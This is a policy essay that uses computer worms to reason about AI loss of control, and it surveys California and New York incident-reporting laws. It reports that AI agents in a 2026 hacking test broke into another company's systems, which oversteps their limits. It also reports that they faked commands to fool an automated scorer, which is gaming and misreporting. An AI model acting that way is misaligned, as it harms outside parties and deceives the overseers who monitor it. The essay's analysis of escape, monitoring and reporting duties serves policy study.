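One reason to expect trouble is that outsiders may not be able to study an AI agent the way volunteers studied worms. Every machine a worm infected held a copy of it, but an agent working from its developer's computers leaves no copy of the model behind. Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from trying other targets.

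The victim may also blame the wrong party. Many of the experts Bailey spoke to before OpenAI came forward had assumed that a foreign government was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to determine who was responsible. An exercise can't show what real officials would do, but the concern is reasonable, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack might retaliate against a country that did nothing.

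The July incident, however, needed no diplomacy. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and neither had much to gain from hiding what it knew from the other. Informal cooperation would face a much harder test if AI agents at a Chinese company broke into an American bank, or the reverse, while each government suspected the other of spying. No known incident shows how well it would work then.

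The weak response to worms may also be poor evidence of how governments would treat AI. NotPetya's estimated cost of $10 billion was about 0.01 percent of the world's economic output in 2017. Governments may have done little because they found the damage tolerable. If so, they would probably do more about a larger threat, though perhaps only after it had caused serious harm.

### Responding to accidents or preventing them

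Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that governments should prepare, not any particular way of preparing. Governments could simply agree to warn one another and practise a joint response. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses available. Worms offer little evidence about such a halt, because no one has tried to stop the development of malware worldwide, and anyone with a computer could have ignored such an attempt.

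The Foundation for American Innovation draws almost the opposite conclusion from the Morris worm. It warns that governments may slow progress without making anyone safer if they ban whole categories of experiments instead of building the capacity to respond when one escapes. The people who defended the internet in 1988 succeeded partly because they happened to know one another's phone numbers. The foundation sees the main task as building a larger and more dependable version of that network of contacts, because hostile attackers won't explain afterwards how their agents worked. Jackson (2026) also argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

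Much of this is compatible with the argument from worms. A response network with members in several countries is itself an international arrangement that people must make in advance. The main disagreement is about whether to forbid some experiments as well.

That depends largely on how bad the first serious accident would be. People can learn from accidents that are small enough to recover from and visible enough to study, such as the Morris worm. The Foundation borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from Perrow, but he used it to suggest that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation replies that society can also decide that an accident would cost less than a redesign. This answer is reasonable for accidents like the one in July 2026, but poor for the case that Vermeer studied, where no response is likely to be reliable and there might be no chance to apply the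 lessons.

Governments can also allow an experiment with conditions instead of banning it. OpenAI could have tested its agents' hacking skills while running the systems it already had for checking their reasoning. A rule requiring such monitoring would have allowed the test, and the monitoring might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Someone would have to enforce the rule, but it would be much easier to accept than a general halt.

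In early 2025, before the incident, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 categories of measures for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The specialists were not very hopeful about any of the legal options, though their views may have changed since.

### Are the cases too different?

A sceptic could argue that worms are perhaps too different from AI for us to learn anything from the comparison. A worm has no goal beyond its instructions, its maker is usually hiding, and it runs on hijacked computers. A leading AI model can plan, a well-known company makes it, and it runs mostly in data centres that the company owns or rents.

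An AI system's ability to change its methods makes it harder to stop than a worm, but its need for expensive hardware makes it easier to stop. Comparing the two is of little use for predicting whether AI will escape. It is more useful for learning which differences affect control, because each worm shows a particular way of losing it. For instance, PlugX kept spreading after its operators had lost the server that commanded it, so it matters a great deal who controls the computers on which an AI model runs.

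Researchers face the same problem with the more popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines how useful the history of nuclear weapons can be, given how much they differ from AI. It finds that the comparison supplies concepts for describing how states behave, including how their behavior differs between the two fields. Worms similarly help describe loss of control, because they show that a creator can lose one kind of control and keep another.

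Relying too much on the comparison is risky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy can become entrenched because people gather evidence that fits it. If investigators think of every AI incident as a worm, they may focus on finding escaped copies and overlook an agent doing harm from inside its developer's own network.

### Whether programs that act alone have a precedent

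Another possible objection is that governments have never had to control a technology that acts by itself. People have to operate warheads and reactors, so nuclear treaties are rules for people. On this view, an autonomous AI system would be a completely new problem.

The problem isn't completely new. The Conficker worm kept spreading after its makers had become too afraid to use it, and punishing them would not have stopped it. Infectious diseases are a much older example of something that spreads without an operator. But there is no good precedent for a program that can choose new methods and respond to the people trying to stop it.

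Worms are much less useful as a guide to solutions, because no international body has ever controlled them. A government looking for a working model of international control would learn more from quarantine and disease outbreak reporting.

### What AI has that malware lacked

People who want to control AI have some advantages that were never available against worms.

| | Makers of worms | Developers of leading AI models |
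|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Anyone with the skill and a suitable exploit | A small number of companies |
| Whether outsiders know them | Usually not | Yes |
| What they need | An ordinary computer | Very large numbers of scarce chips |
| Where the program runs | On the victims' machines | Mostly on machines the developer owns or rents |
| Duty to report an escape | No special duty | In some American states, if the harm or risk is severe |

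California and New York use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers their AI laws cover. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do this. Suppliers and electricity companies would notice a company assembling thousands of such chips, but a government could easily miss somebody writing a worm.

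These advantages weaken once a model's weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without the developer's knowledge. In August, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown. Controls that rely on a few companies would then cover the newest models but miss many dangerous ones.

The reporting duties are new. California's law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. That period starts when the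 developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't delay reporting by investigating until it is certain (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

Both states use the same narrow definition of an incident. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Finally, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to produce it.

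By this definition, the Morris worm would not have been reportable even if an AI system had caused it. It injured nobody, and even the inflated damage estimate of $96 million was far below $1 billion. Bailey writes that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered the reporting rules in California, New York or Illinois either. That is clearly right for the categories that require injury or $1 billion in damage.

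Whether the deception category applies is less certain. Bailey was writing a month before the detailed investigations, which found that agents had faked some of their commands in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that this was an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the fakes did not make a catastrophe more likely. If a company can reasonably doubt whether it has to report agents breaking into another company, the laws will probably miss many of the most useful warnings.

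The deadlines wouldn't have made much difference in July, since OpenAI announced its part in the attack two days after the first alert on 19 July. They would also be too slow to help during an outbreak as fast as Slammer or WannaCry. A report that arrives after 72 hours is more useful for finding patterns across several companies, or for warning others about a method that agents might try again.

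Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests and instead have the state publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The laws cover only frontier models, so an escape by a small open model like those in Palisade's experiment would probably fall outside them. California encourages developers to report such incidents but doesn't require it.

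Officials in either state may pass a report to certain other parts of government. But neither law requires anyone to warn another country, even if the AI system has already broken into computers there.
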